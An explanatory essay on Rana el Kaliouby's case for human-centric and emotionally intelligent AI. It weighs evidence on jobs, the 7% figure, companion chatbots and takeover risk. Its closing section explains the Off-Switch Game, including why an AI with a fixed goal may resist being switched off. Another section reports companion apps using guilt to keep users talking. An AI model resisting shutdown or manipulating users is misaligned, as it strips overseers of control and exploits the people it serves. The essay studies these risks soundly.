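# Rana el Kaliouby on human-centric AI and AI risk

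## Who Rana el Kaliouby is and what she means by human-centric AI

Rana el Kaliouby is an Egyptian-American computer scientist, entrepreneur and investor. She became known for her work on emotion AI, software that infers people's emotional states from signals such as facial expression and tone of voice. In 2009 she co-founded Affectiva to sell it. Since Affectiva was sold in 2021, she has invested in young AI companies, most recently through her venture firm, Blue Tulip Ventures. She has also hosted the podcast *Pioneers of AI* since 2024. In both roles she argues for what she calls human-centric AI, by which she means systems that extend what people can do, address serious problems and come from developers who have thought about the harm their systems might cause.

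### Career and financial interests

El Kaliouby grew up in Egypt and Kuwait and began a PhD at Cambridge in 2000. In a 2018 interview, she recalled spending long hours there at a laptop that had data on her identity and location but not on how she felt. She also relied on it for much of her contact with her family, who could not tell from her typed messages that she was crying. For her doctorate, she built software to read emotions from faces. A fellow student pointed out that people with autism often find that task hard, and she later trained her algorithms on material that the university's autism researchers had compiled to teach children about facial expressions. The first use she found for the technology was to help people with something they found difficult, and she has described good AI in much the same terms ever since.

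In 2006 she joined the MIT Media Lab to work with Rosalind Picard, who had argued in the 1990s that computers should recognise and respond to emotion. Their team mounted a camera on a pair of glasses and gave autistic children at a school in Providence, Rhode Island, live feedback on the faces in front of them. El Kaliouby reports that the children made more eye contact. The lab's corporate sponsors were interested in other uses, including testing advertisements and monitoring drivers. In Masters of Scale's *What AI needs to focus on right now*, she says that when she and Picard asked the lab's director for money to hire more students, he told them the work had stopped being research and become a commercial opportunity. Affectiva sold first to advertisers and later to carmakers. Smart Eye, a Swedish company, bought it in 2021.

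El Kaliouby invests in the kind of AI she recommends, so she stands to gain if such companies do well. She made about 40 investments with a partner, Rob May, before starting Blue Tulip with a former Affectiva colleague. XPRIZE's *Dr. Rana el Kaliouby*, a short biography, also lists her as general partner at AI Operators Fund and venture partner at BOLD Capital. Her podcast belongs to the same network as *Masters of Scale*, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's business podcast. Several of her fullest statements since 2024 come from interviews on that network's shows, with hosts who introduce her as a friend. These interviews are a reliable guide to what she thinks, but the hosts seldom ask hard follow-up questions.

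### The definition and its parts

In 2024 el Kaliouby said that AI could make a lot of money and still be good for people, by making them healthier, more productive and better informed. In late 2025 she told Kirsner (2025), in *Is AI a Bubble… or a Massive Opportunity?*, that human-centric AI "amplifies and augments human ability". At South by Southwest in 2026, in a conversation released as Masters of Scale's *Humanize AI before it dehumanizes us*, she said that AI should not replace people's abilities. She was less definite in April 2026, when the MIT professor Sinan Aral interviewed her for Masters of Scale's *ChatGPT doesn't want you to email your ex*. She described AI that does "not necessarily" replace human abilities, and added that this was debatable because some jobs will be automated.

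The first part of the definition is augmentation, which means using AI to help a person do more rather than to do the work in their place. El Kaliouby illustrated it at South by Southwest with her digital twin, a video likeness of herself. She enjoys being on stage and would not want the twin to take her seat there, but she would happily send it to China to speak Mandarin, which she does not know. The twin gives el Kaliouby an ability she lacks, but it also does work for which she might otherwise have hired an interpreter, so whether a system augments or replaces people depends on whose position one takes.

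Her second requirement is that AI should help with big problems, such as the cost of health care or damage to the climate. The third is that founders build responsibly, which means considering bias in their data and how customers could misuse the product. In Constellation Research's profile *Rana el Kaliouby*, she called the combination "wholesome AI", good for human health and for the environment. A product can meet one requirement while failing another. For example, careful developers might build software that cuts the cost of medicine by replacing hospital staff. El Kaliouby does not say in these interviews which requirement should give way when they conflict.

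Blue Tulip looks for companies in three areas:

- **Health.** Her usual example is Synthpop, which automates paperwork and telephone calls for clinics. She invested in it before she started Blue Tulip.
- **Work.** Tough Day makes an AI manager called Tuffy, which employees can ask about company policy or about a conflict they do not want to take to human resources. El Kaliouby told Kirsner that an employers' association in Hawaii would be the first to deploy it, across thousands of companies, and that an average session lasted about 45 minutes.
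- **Sustainable living.** This area takes in food, energy, manufacturing and robotics. In Masters of Scale's *5 bold AI predictions for 2025* she said she had invested in several companies whose robots pack food, using cameras to find and scoop rice or blueberries.

### Is technology neutral?

El Kaliouby is an optimist about AI. In 2018 she argued that technology is neutral and that what matters is how people decide to use it. She said people could use it well, as Affectiva had by concentrating on beneficial applications, and that AI would on balance benefit humanity if the rest of the industry did the same.

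Affectiva's history is the best evidence for the premise. The same basic technique, recognising expressions on video, helped autistic children look at faces, showed advertisers when viewers smiled, and could alert a driver who was nodding off. In 2011 the venture arm of a security agency offered the company money and wanted to use the technique for surveillance. The software would have worked for this too, and Affectiva was running short of money, but the founders declined because people under surveillance have not agreed to have their emotions analysed.

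A finished product is harder to call neutral. A company that earns more the longer people stay on its app has a reason to design a chatbot that is hard to leave, and that design affects every user, including those with the best intentions. Aral made a similar point at MIT, complaining that in twenty years the technology industry had found no business model more creative than engagement. He also warned that AI able to read feelings could become a testing ground for manipulation. El Kaliouby agreed that manipulation worries her. In her predictions for 2025, she had already conceded that incentives matter when she praised Replika, a maker of AI companions, for carrying no advertising. Without it, a Replika companion has no incentive to talk its user into buying a pair of glasses. If incentives matter that much, they settle a good part of the outcome before anyone opens the app. As an investor,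 she relies on the same assumption, since questioning founders about how they build would achieve little if only later use mattered.

The argument holds if we stretch "use" to include design and business model, which people also choose, but it then supports less optimism. It shows that AI's effects are open to human choice, but not who chooses or what they want. El Kaliouby told Kirsner that she worries about power in AI being concentrated in few hands, and that this was one of her main reasons for becoming an investor. Affectiva's refusal in 2011 is limited as evidence in the same way, because it bound only Affectiva and a less scrupulous competitor could have taken the contract.

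### From partnership to automation

When an interviewer asked el Kaliouby in 2018 whether AI would disrupt the job market, she described a "human-technology partnership". She was not concerned, and expected that some jobs would disappear, as some always have, and that new ones would appear that nobody could yet picture. She imagined a nurse with twenty patients, each with a nurse avatar or robot, where the human nurse steps in only when the machine cannot handle a problem. Teaching software would similarly support teachers where there are too few of them.

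Both examples keep a human in the job but don't specify how many humans. Suppose robots let each nurse look after twenty patients instead of five. If a shortage of nurses has left patients without care, the same nurses can now reach four times as many people. If every patient already had a nurse, the employer can manage with a quarter of the staff. In her examples of augmentation, el Kaliouby tends to assume there is a shortage.

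El Kaliouby predicted that in ten years nobody would be driving a truck. Instead, someone at home would watch over "100 fleets" and occasionally take control of a vehicle. She offered this as another example of partnership, but it is the clearest case of replacement in the interview. Even if she meant a hundred trucks, one job would replace a hundred.

The prediction's deadline is 2028, and driverless trucking now exists on a small scale. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes a sector that retreated in the early 2020s, when Waymo and Uber gave up their truck projects and several start-ups closed. Aurora, the current leader, had covered 440,000 miles on ten driverless routes across the southern United States by June 2026, and the freight carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks fitted with its system. The manufacturer Roush aims to be building Aurora-equipped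 trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Aurora's rival Kodiak had turned from interstate freight to hauling sand for oilfields. In September, Kodiak's chief executive promised a first unsupervised truck by the end of the year, according to *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks* (Hays, 2026). On December 1, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described the company's driverless highway debut as approaching.

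At 1,000 trucks a year, Roush would add about 2,000 by the end of 2028, in a country where trucks move more than 30 million tons of goods every day. El Kaliouby was right about the direction but will almost certainly be wrong about the date. Part of the reason is that drivers have duties besides driving. When a truck breaks down on a highway, the law requires someone to set out flares or similar warnings. A driverless truck has nobody in the cab to do this, which Paxton names as one of the main obstacles Aurora has faced. This lends some support to el Kaliouby's general view that machines take over tasks more readily than whole jobs.

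Trucking also tests the idea that automation fills jobs no one wants. Paxton writes that carriers struggle to hire drivers despite good wages, because the hours are long and the work is hard. But Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak, only days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. Carriers can be short of drivers while their current drivers still want to keep their jobs. When Kirsner asked el Kaliouby in 2025 whether the automation of every truck-driving job was plausible enough to worry about, she replied that her biggest concern was what AI does to human relationships, and did not return to trucking.

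She faced the question more directly at South by Southwest. Her host, Bob Safian, played a clip from her own podcast in which the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla predicts a billion two-legged robots by the early 2040s, doing more work than all of humanity does today. People are terrified of losing their jobs to them, Khosla says, "and they should be." El Kaliouby said she disagreed "a little bit". She rejected the science-fiction picture of robots seizing control, which Khosla had not raised in the clip, but she agreed with him that robots will take over a lot of jobs. These, she said, will often be repetitive or dangerous ones. Her example was a company her firm was considering, which builds humanoid robots to weld ships. The work is dangerous and too few people want it.

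El Kaliouby did not dispute Khosla's number or his timetable. They differ on how people should feel about the change, and her answer depends on robots taking the tasks that humans would rather not do. That is a reasonable hope for ship welding but a weaker one in general, because employers decide what to automate, and they have as much reason to automate a pleasant job as an unpleasant one if the machine is cheaper. An unpleasant job may also be the best-paid work a person can get. She acknowledged part of the difficulty when she said that people will have to think about what they want to do instead.

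### Synthpop

Synthpop is the most useful of her examples, because she has described its likely effect on employment herself and the company has published figures. When Synthpop (2024) announced its first large funding round, it listed its software's tasks as patient intake, forms, data entry, checking orders and working out insurers' rules. By late 2025 it also had a voice agent that telephoned insurers on patients' behalf. In February 2026, when it announced a further $15 million, the company added referrals, claims follow-up and prior authorisation, in which a clinic obtains an insurer's consent before treatment. Synthpop said it could automate up to 80% of health-care business processes.

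Synthpop says its software completes workflows that used to take 40 minutes in less than one, at a fifth of the cost of human labour. The company also reported processing more than 2 million patients over the previous year. If each patient had needed one 40-minute workflow, the software would have done about 1.3 million hours of clerical work, roughly a year's work for 670 full-time employees. This only indicates the scale, because the company did not publish the number of workflows per patient or any staffing figures, and all its numbers come from a press release aimed at customers and investors.

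Patients may get treatment sooner if approvals arrive faster, and doctors and nurses may spend fewer hours on paperwork. El Kaliouby said at MIT that a health organisation may not need as many administrators as it has now, and that those who stay would supervise a team of AI agents. The people most at risk are those a clinic would have hired next to enter data or wait on hold with an insurer, because a clinic can shrink its office staff by not replacing people who leave. Insurers' staff may be affected next. El Kaliouby told Kirsner that the head of a Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer had contacted Synthpop after noticing hundreds of thousands of calls from one number, and she expects AI agents eventually to handle both sides of these calls.

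Like el Kaliouby, Synthpop's investors cite a staff shortage to make their case. Marco DeMeireles of Ansa Capital, which led the 2026 funding round, says in the Synthpop announcement that providers lack the staff to meet rising demand. A short-staffed clinic could use the software to treat more patients with the same office staff, while a clinic under pressure to cut costs could treat the same number with fewer staff. A price set against "traditional human labor spend" will appeal to both.

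The company has a mixed record by her own definition. It addresses a large problem, since American health care spends a great deal of money on administration. It augments clinicians and some administrators but replaces other administrators. Its voice agent is an awkward fit with responsible building, because it imitates the chief executive's voice down to the "umm" and does not disclose to the insurer's staff that it is a machine. El Kaliouby confirmed this when Kirsner asked, but did not say whether she thought the agent should disclose it.

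Her own firm, Blue Tulip, is going through a small version of the same change. It has an AI chief of staff, Blu, which does research and updates the firm's contact records. El Kaliouby said at South by Southwest that Blu had made her wonder what to do with junior team members, whose roles she expects to be redefined around AI. Safian offered some contrary evidence. The chief executives of Accenture and Cloudflare had recently told him that they were hiring more young people than expected, because recent graduates already know the tools, and that they worried about employees in the middle. El Kaliouby's forecasts for start-ups point toward much smaller staffs. Her Masters of Scale predictions for 2025 included the first billion-dollar company with its founder as the only employee and AI agents for marketing, sales, coding and legal work.

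## Her case that emotionally intelligent AI can strengthen human connection

El Kaliouby worries more about AI's effect on people's relationships than about its effect on their jobs, but she does not want to keep it out of personal life. She wants AI to understand people better, and she thinks it could then help them understand one another. In her terms, developers have concentrated on AI's IQ, or reasoning ability, and it lacks EQ, or emotional intelligence.

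### The argument and her examples

El Kaliouby's argument starts from the view that people convey most of what they mean through facial expression, tone of voice, gesture and posture. Most AI handles only the words, so it cannot tell that a user is stressed or sad unless the user says so. She argues that EQ matters at least as much as IQ in people, because those who have it make better managers, partners and friends, and she expects it to matter as much in machines. In her Masters of Scale conversation at South by Southwest in March 2026, she said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will need emotional and social intelligence too.

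She concludes that AI able to read feelings would serve its users better and could also bring them closer to other people. The second conclusion needs its own evidence. A car that detects when its driver is tired is a better car, but that doesn't improve the driver's relationships with other people.

Her oldest evidence is the pair of camera glasses that she and Picard's team tried with autistic children. At first the camera recorded mostly floor and ceiling, because the children were not looking at faces. The team revised the prototype as the children commented on it. Live feedback first encouraged a child to face the other person, then identified the emotion that person was showing. She gives no figures for the improvement in eye contact. It may owe little to emotion AI, since software only has to detect a face to prompt a child to look at it.

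A later trial by a different team gives firmer support. In *Effect of Wearable Digital Intervention for Improving Socialization in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Voss and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 71 children to their usual therapy, with or without smart glasses that identified facial expressions. After six weeks, the children with glasses had gained about 4.6 points more on a standard scale of social skills. However, the parents who rated them knew which children had the glasses, and the groups did not differ significantly on three other main measures. The trial is still the best kind of evidence for el Kaliouby's view, because the software was meant to help children deal with other people.

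In *Relax*, a 2017 essay for the World Economic Forum, el Kaliouby extended the idea to everyone. She imagined that by 2030 every device would contain an emotion chip. In her scenario, an assistant detects from a traveller's face and voice that she is exhausted after a night flight, and offers to move her meetings. An autistic colleague wears glasses that turn other people's expressions into probability scores. A company dashboard flags unusual anxiety in the Jordan team, and the assistant schedules a trip to Amman. El Kaliouby predicted that people would become more empathetic as a result. But the dashboard also lets a boss monitor her employees' feelings, which they may not experience as empathy. In 2018 el Kaliouby said that using such data to single out a disengaged employee would be "a total abuse".

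By 2026 she was talking less about reading feelings and more about keeping track of relationships. When Aral asked in their Masters of Scale interview what she meant by "relationship-intelligent AI", she replied that she can track her steps and sleep but not the health of her relationships. Her model for it is a scene in *The Devil Wears Prada* in which an assistant whispers a guest's name to her forgetful boss. Blue Tulip has invested in two companies working on parts of this: GoodWord, for consumers, and Via AI, which helps salespeople find someone who can introduce them to a customer.

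Such products work from emails, calendars, messages and notes, so they can succeed even if software is never able to read faces. But they need access to that data, and Aral, who had co-founded a similar company, recalled how hard it was to persuade users to connect their email and LinkedIn accounts. El Kaliouby agreed that trust was a big issue. Consent is also a problem, because the guest at the party has not agreed to let a stranger's software identify him, and Affectiva turned down surveillance work because it lacked that kind of consent. People also like others to remember their names because it suggests they made an impression, and it will suggest that less once everyone suspects that software supplied the name.

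### Where the 7% figure comes from

El Kaliouby has given figures for her first premise since at least 2018, when she said that 55% of the signals people respond to are in the face and gestures, 38% in tone of voice and 7% in the choice of words. She said companies that analyse tweets and text messages were therefore working with 7% of human communication, and Affectiva was trying to capture the other 93%. She repeated the 7% and 93% figures at South by Southwest.

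The numbers come from two experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published with colleagues in 1967. Dori-Hacohen (2024), in *93% of all misinformation is nonverbal*, describes how they worked. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, judged messages whose parts could conflict, such as a friendly word in an unfriendly tone. One experiment set words against tone, and the other set tone against photographs of faces. The last paragraph of the second paper combined the results into a formula, which Mehrabian later wrote as:

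Total liking = 7% verbal liking + 38% vocal liking + 55% facial liking

The percentages are weights that describe how much each channel affected a listener's judgement of whether the speaker felt liking, not how much of a message's meaning each channel carries. Even for liking, the evidence is thin. Lapakko (2007), in *Communication is 93% Nonverbal*, notes that neither experiment compared words, voice and face together. The main one used 37 female psychology students and a single spoken word, "maybe", so word choice could contribute very little. The textbook chapter *Nonverbal Communication* gives the number of participants as 17 and says the results have never been replicated.

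Mehrabian himself rejects the general claim. On *Silent Messages*, a web page about his book of that name, he warns that the equation applies only when people are talking about their feelings or attitudes. In a 1995 letter that Lapakko quotes, he called the wider reading "absurd" and gave the example of telling someone which drawer of his desk holds an eraser. Many others make the same claim as el Kaliouby, however. Lapakko examined 79 web pages that gave the figures, including one from MIT's careers office, and found that 75 repeated them without question.

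She sometimes puts the nonverbal share of communication at 90%. More cautious writers say 60 to 65%, but that figure is also poorly supported. Dori-Hacohen traces it to the anthropologist Ray Birdwhistell, who offered it as a guess "in pseudostatistics" and was probably joking. Birdwhistell thought that speech and movement worked together and could not be separated into shares. Dori-Hacohen argues that someone listening to a talk in an unfamiliar language might pick up the speaker's stance, but not 90% of the meaning.

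El Kaliouby's case does not depend on the number. Tone and expression convey things that words leave out, especially when they conflict with the words. Her tearful chats from Cambridge with her family are a good example. They justify building software that detects more than text, but they do not show that text conveys almost no feeling.

### Can software read a face?

Noticing an expression is easier than knowing what it means. The most thorough challenge to emotion AI is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019), which reviewed research on whether people in a given emotional state reliably make the expected face, and whether they make that face only in that state. Neither was true consistently enough to support confident inferences about individuals. On average, adults scowled in only about 30% of the cases in which they were angry, and people also scowl when they are concentrating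 or have heard a bad joke. Software that equates scowling with anger would miss most angry people and label some calm people angry.

El Kaliouby also said in 2018 that a smile is a smile everywhere, with cultural rules about when to show it, and newer work gives her some support. Cowen and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used machine learning to study 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that the links between expressions and situations, such as weddings or fireworks, were about 70% the same across 12 world regions. But they did not measure what anyone in the videos felt, which was the question Barrett's team had raised.

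When Lex Fridman put Barrett's criticism to her on his podcast in 2022, el Kaliouby agreed with much of it. A person may smile without being happy, she said, or frown from anger, confusion or constipation, and it is dangerous to assume otherwise. She said Affectiva was trying only to measure what appeared on the face, not to identify anyone's true inner state. Her solution is to add context and other signals, such as voice, gesture and heart rate.

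That defence suits Affectiva's main products. If thousands of viewers smile at the same moment in an advertisement, the advertiser learns something useful whether or not they are happy. A camera in a car can look for closing eyes and a nodding head, which have few likely causes in a driver. The task is much harder for the assistant in her 2017 essay, which follows one person through every part of her life and is supposed to recognise her "most nuanced" emotional states. More context should help, but the technology is least certain in the setting where el Kaliouby hopes it will do the most for people.

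### Does the industry ignore EQ?

At South by Southwest, el Kaliouby said that developers build what they measure, that all of today's AI benchmarks are "very IQ focused", and that the field needs benchmarks for EQ. Several such benchmarks already existed. In Paech's *EQ-Bench* (2023), language models rate how strongly characters in a written dialogue would feel various emotions. *EmoBench* (Sabour and colleagues, 2024) has 400 questions about understanding emotions and deciding what to do about them, and *EmoBench-M* (2025) added video and speech.

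Models do well on written tests of this kind. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests designed for people. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the human comparison groups. Choosing the best response to an upset colleague on a multiple-choice test is different from comforting one. But the models had only words to work with, and could hardly have scored so well if words held only 7% of the relevant information. Paech also found that scores on EQ-Bench correlated strongly with scores on a broad test of academic knowledge, which suggests that EQ and IQ are less separate in language models than el Kaliouby assumes.

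Aral told her about a related result from a competition at MIT in which AI agents negotiated with one another. Warm agents did better overall because they reached agreement more often, although they claimed less value in the deals they made. He and el Kaliouby both took this as support for EQ in machines. It also shows that an agent can benefit from seeming warm without reading human faces.

Her description of AI as oblivious to everything but words is also becoming outdated. In Masters of Scale's *I gave AI a year of my life*, the technology journalist Joanna Stern tells her about pointing ChatGPT's live video mode at her son's sick pet, a praying mantis. ChatGPT said the insect was pregnant, but it was dying. The ability to see has become common in AI faster than the ability to understand what is seen. El Kaliouby is right that the best-known benchmarks concentrate on mathematics, coding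 and science. The larger gap for her purposes is that a high score on any of these EQ tests doesn't show whether people who use the system become closer to their friends.

### A thought partner or a substitute friend

El Kaliouby has had doubts about this herself for years. In the Fridman interview she said that an emotionally intelligent machine would be "amazing at empathy by definition", always available and never bored. She also said she did not know how she felt about Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot that people confide in about domestic violence and suicide attempts. Her family once owned Jibo, a small social robot, and when its maker ran out of money and shut it down, her son, then about ten, was in tears. She had thought his attachment was a good one, but its strength surprised her. When she told Stern the story in 2026, she recalled having to ask herself whether she liked it.

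Her solution is to distinguish between two uses of AI. She told Aral that she loves the idea of an AI "thought partner" but is very uncomfortable with a companion that replaces a friend or partner. At South by Southwest, she accepted that a chatbot could support someone lying awake worrying at two in the morning, as long as humans oversee it. She uses ChatGPT for relationship advice herself. When she showed it a letter to a former boyfriend, expecting praise, it firmly told her not to send it. Chatbots do not always flatter, then, though one good answer is weak evidence of how they usually behave.

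Late in 2025 el Kaliouby acknowledged to Kirsner that the line between a helpful copilot and a companion that draws people away from each other is "very fine". Stern found it easy to cross when, as an experiment and with her wife's approval, she took an AI boyfriend on a five-hour drive. She found the conversation in some ways better than one with a person, because she could talk about herself the whole time. She worried about young people whose first romance is with something that always says yes.

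Aza Raskin, who invented infinite scroll and co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, thinks commercial incentives will push companies to build AI that competes with human relationships, whatever their founders intend. In Masters of Scale's *Designing AI for people and the planet*, he recalls the Netflix executive Reed Hastings saying that his company's chief competitor was sleep. Raskin argues that an AI companion's chief competitor is human relationships, since time with a friend is time away from the app. He calls the result a "race to intimacy". El Kaliouby replies that this is one of her main concerns. She says AI has not replaced her own relationships, but she can see a "slippery slope".

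AI that reads emotions better would make the problem Raskin describes worse if the incentives stayed the same. In 2018 el Kaliouby argued that technology should consider a person's mental state when it tries to persuade them to sleep, eat or work better. A company could use the same ability to sell things or keep someone talking. She recognizes this risk and says Affectiva refused work on political polling because others could easily misuse the technique to influence votes. As an investor, she looks for founders who set their own limits to prevent manipulation, but they may also come under pressure. She suggested to Kirsner that Tuffy, the AI manager in her portfolio, might send someone back to their human boss after four hours a day, but she had also cited its long average sessions as a sign of success.

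*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas and colleagues, gives evidence that companion apps already manipulate users through text alone. The researchers examined 1,200 goodbyes to six popular apps. In more than a third of cases, the app responded with guilt, a hint that the user would miss something, or another tactic to delay them. In experiments, such replies increased the amount people wrote after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Replika was among the apps that used these tactics. El Kaliouby had praised it for carrying no advertising, but a company that sells subscriptions also has reasons to keep people attached.

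### What the trials found

Whether companions make people lonelier is a separate question, and the experimental evidence on it is less alarming than Raskin's view. In an earlier paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. They followed some participants for a week and saw repeated short-term relief. That supports el Kaliouby's view that companions meet a real need, but a week is too short to show how they affect friendships.

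In the largest trial, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks (Fang and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some to a more expressive one. The researchers also asked each person to discuss either personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to go with less emotional dependence than open-ended ones.

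Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this result does not show that chatbots cause loneliness. Lonely people may simply have talked to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one at all did good or harm.

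Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included such a group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. This is reassuring about light use by adults, but it doesn't settle el Kaliouby's fear, which concerns teenagers and people who talk to a chatbot for hours over years. Her proposal that bots should send heavy users back to people would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give some users a version that does so and compare how much time each group then spends with friends.

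### The essay about her daughter

In May 2026 el Kaliouby published a LinkedIn essay, *I'm an AI Scientist, My Daughter Refuses To Use AI*, which had more than 150,000 views. In the essay, she accepted her daughter's choice but urged readers to "lean into it, be playful, and don't get left behind". She then invited her daughter, and a son who uses AI for nearly everything, to debate it on her podcast, in Masters of Scale's *What my kids taught me about the AI divide*.

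El Kaliouby's daughter objected mainly to losing the ability to think. She argued that people work out what they believe by writing, and that someone who asks a chatbot for the essay skips that work. Beginners are worst off, she said, because they can't yet tell whether the answer is any good. She also thought the word "playful" made AI sound harmless. El Kaliouby called the point about judging quality very important. When Anthropic's service went down, her firm noticed that its staff could still do the work by hand, and she wondered what would happen to people who had never learned how.

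An exchange about email bears most directly on her case. Her son said that he used to ask her for help with drafts, which gave them a good deal of time together, but that he now asks his AI. El Kaliouby said that if this happened everywhere it would affect "the moral fabric of society", and that it would be dangerous if teenagers stopped taking their questions to parents and friends. But helping with an email is just what the AI thought partner she recommends would do. Her son was not using AI as a friend, yet he and his mother still lost a small part of their relationship. Her distinction between two kinds of AI does not prevent this, because people often spend time together to get a practical task done.

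She did not defend the distinction in the episode. She said her daughter had made her see a possible "anti-thesis" to her investment strategy: in a world busy with AI, there may be an opportunity to back "the analog world" of in-person experiences and connections. Her daughter had spent the past year running an evening café for readings, workshops and talks. It had held more than 80 events, all of them full. El Kaliouby said she was still sorting through the idea and named no investment. The idea still differs considerably from the 2017 essay, in which emotion-reading machines brought empathy back.

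## Her answer to fears that AI will take over

The losses el Kaliouby discusses with her children are gradual, but some researchers fear an existential risk, meaning that AI could cause human extinction or permanently end human control of the future. She gave her fullest reply to this fear in an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of conversations with people who build AI. She had appeared in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary partly funded by Elon Musk, and when Ford asked about Musk's warnings, she said she was not concerned.

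El Kaliouby told her interviewer that humanity has bigger problems than AI. She said the idea that robots will take over "takes away our agency as humans", because people design these systems and decide how to deploy them. She added that people can also turn them off, and that AI raises more imminent concerns, above all whether it perpetuates bias. Earlier in the interview, she had said that AGI was "many, many, many, many, many years away". Some of these five claims have held up better than others.

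### How far off is AGI?

El Kaliouby expected a long wait because the AI of 2018 was narrow. Each system did one thing well, and even those that learned a game from scratch had relied on people to set them up. She added that the best language software could not pass a third-grade test. This was a fair description at the time, but she gave no reason to think the technology would change slowly.

AI capabilities improved quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much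 longer tasks in November and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in METR's estimates of human working time could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

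The METR report also partly supports el Kaliouby. Newsroom America describes how METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue. If AGI means matching people across most intellectual tasks, these models have not reached it.

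Forecasters disagree about how long the rest will take. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI will probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff, unless developers deliberately slow down. The most bullish of them had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI has found in its own work, and 41 times Google's. His figures are a good reason to distrust the 2027 date, but even if it is wrong, AI systems are no longer limited to one task each, as they were in 2018.

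El Kaliouby named no year, so her prediction can't strictly be called wrong. But much of her reply to Ford relied on the argument that AI is narrow, which no longer holds. Her more recent view that AGI will need emotional intelligence sets a higher bar for what counts as AGI. It offers little reassurance about control, because a system without emotional intelligence could still be very hard to stop.

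### Bigger problems than AI

El Kaliouby told Ford that growing up in the Middle East during the first Gulf War had shown her how many problems the world needs to solve. Someone who has lived near a war may well consider war more pressing than a machine that does not exist yet. That priority is reasonable, but people still have to check for future dangers while they deal with present ones.

She also said that no machine was close to waking up one day and solving all these problems, so she did not expect robots to take charge while people sat on the beach. She was reassured by how weak AI was. As an investor, however, she hopes it will become strong enough to help with disease and climate change, and the closer it gets to that, the less reassurance its weakness can offer. When she interviewed the MIT physicist Max Tegmark in 2026 for a live podcast episode from Masters of Scale, he said that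 his biggest concern about AI is also his biggest excitement, which is that it will be the most powerful technology in history.

### Two readings of the agency claim

When el Kaliouby says that takeover fears deny human agency, she may be warning against fatalism. People who believe machines will take over no matter what anyone does have little reason to support regulation or refuse to build something dangerous. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give this some support. They report that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, unstable relationships or mental health, and el Kaliouby talks about all three.

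But a message can be true even if it fails to move people. Most people who warn of a takeover do so because they think it can be prevented. Musk, for example, would have had little reason to help pay for a documentary if he thought a takeover was inevitable.

Her words can also be read more boldly, as a prediction that people will stay in control of AI. Only this reading justifies being unconcerned, and it depends on how much control people really have. El Kaliouby herself weakened the point about design a moment later, when she explained that bias worried her because people who train algorithms "don't necessarily know exactly what the algorithm or the neural network is learning". A network that can pick up an unintended prejudice might also pick up an unintended goal. The weakness in her point about deployment is that "we" includes rival companies and governments that want different things.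 Her remaining point is the off switch.

### The off-switch game

Alan Turing had the same thought in a 1951 radio talk, imagining people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine would have reason to let people switch it off. A machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist. As Stuart Russell, a co-author, has put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If a machine has a fixed goal, being switched off will usually prevent it from reaching that goal.

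The game has two players, a person and a robot. The robot is trying to do what is good for the person but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind and moves first. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to approve it or press the off switch.

Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. The robot's options then have these expected values:

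- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for a person who judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is the robot's best option because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm. Waiting gives the robot 6 more than its next best option, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone.

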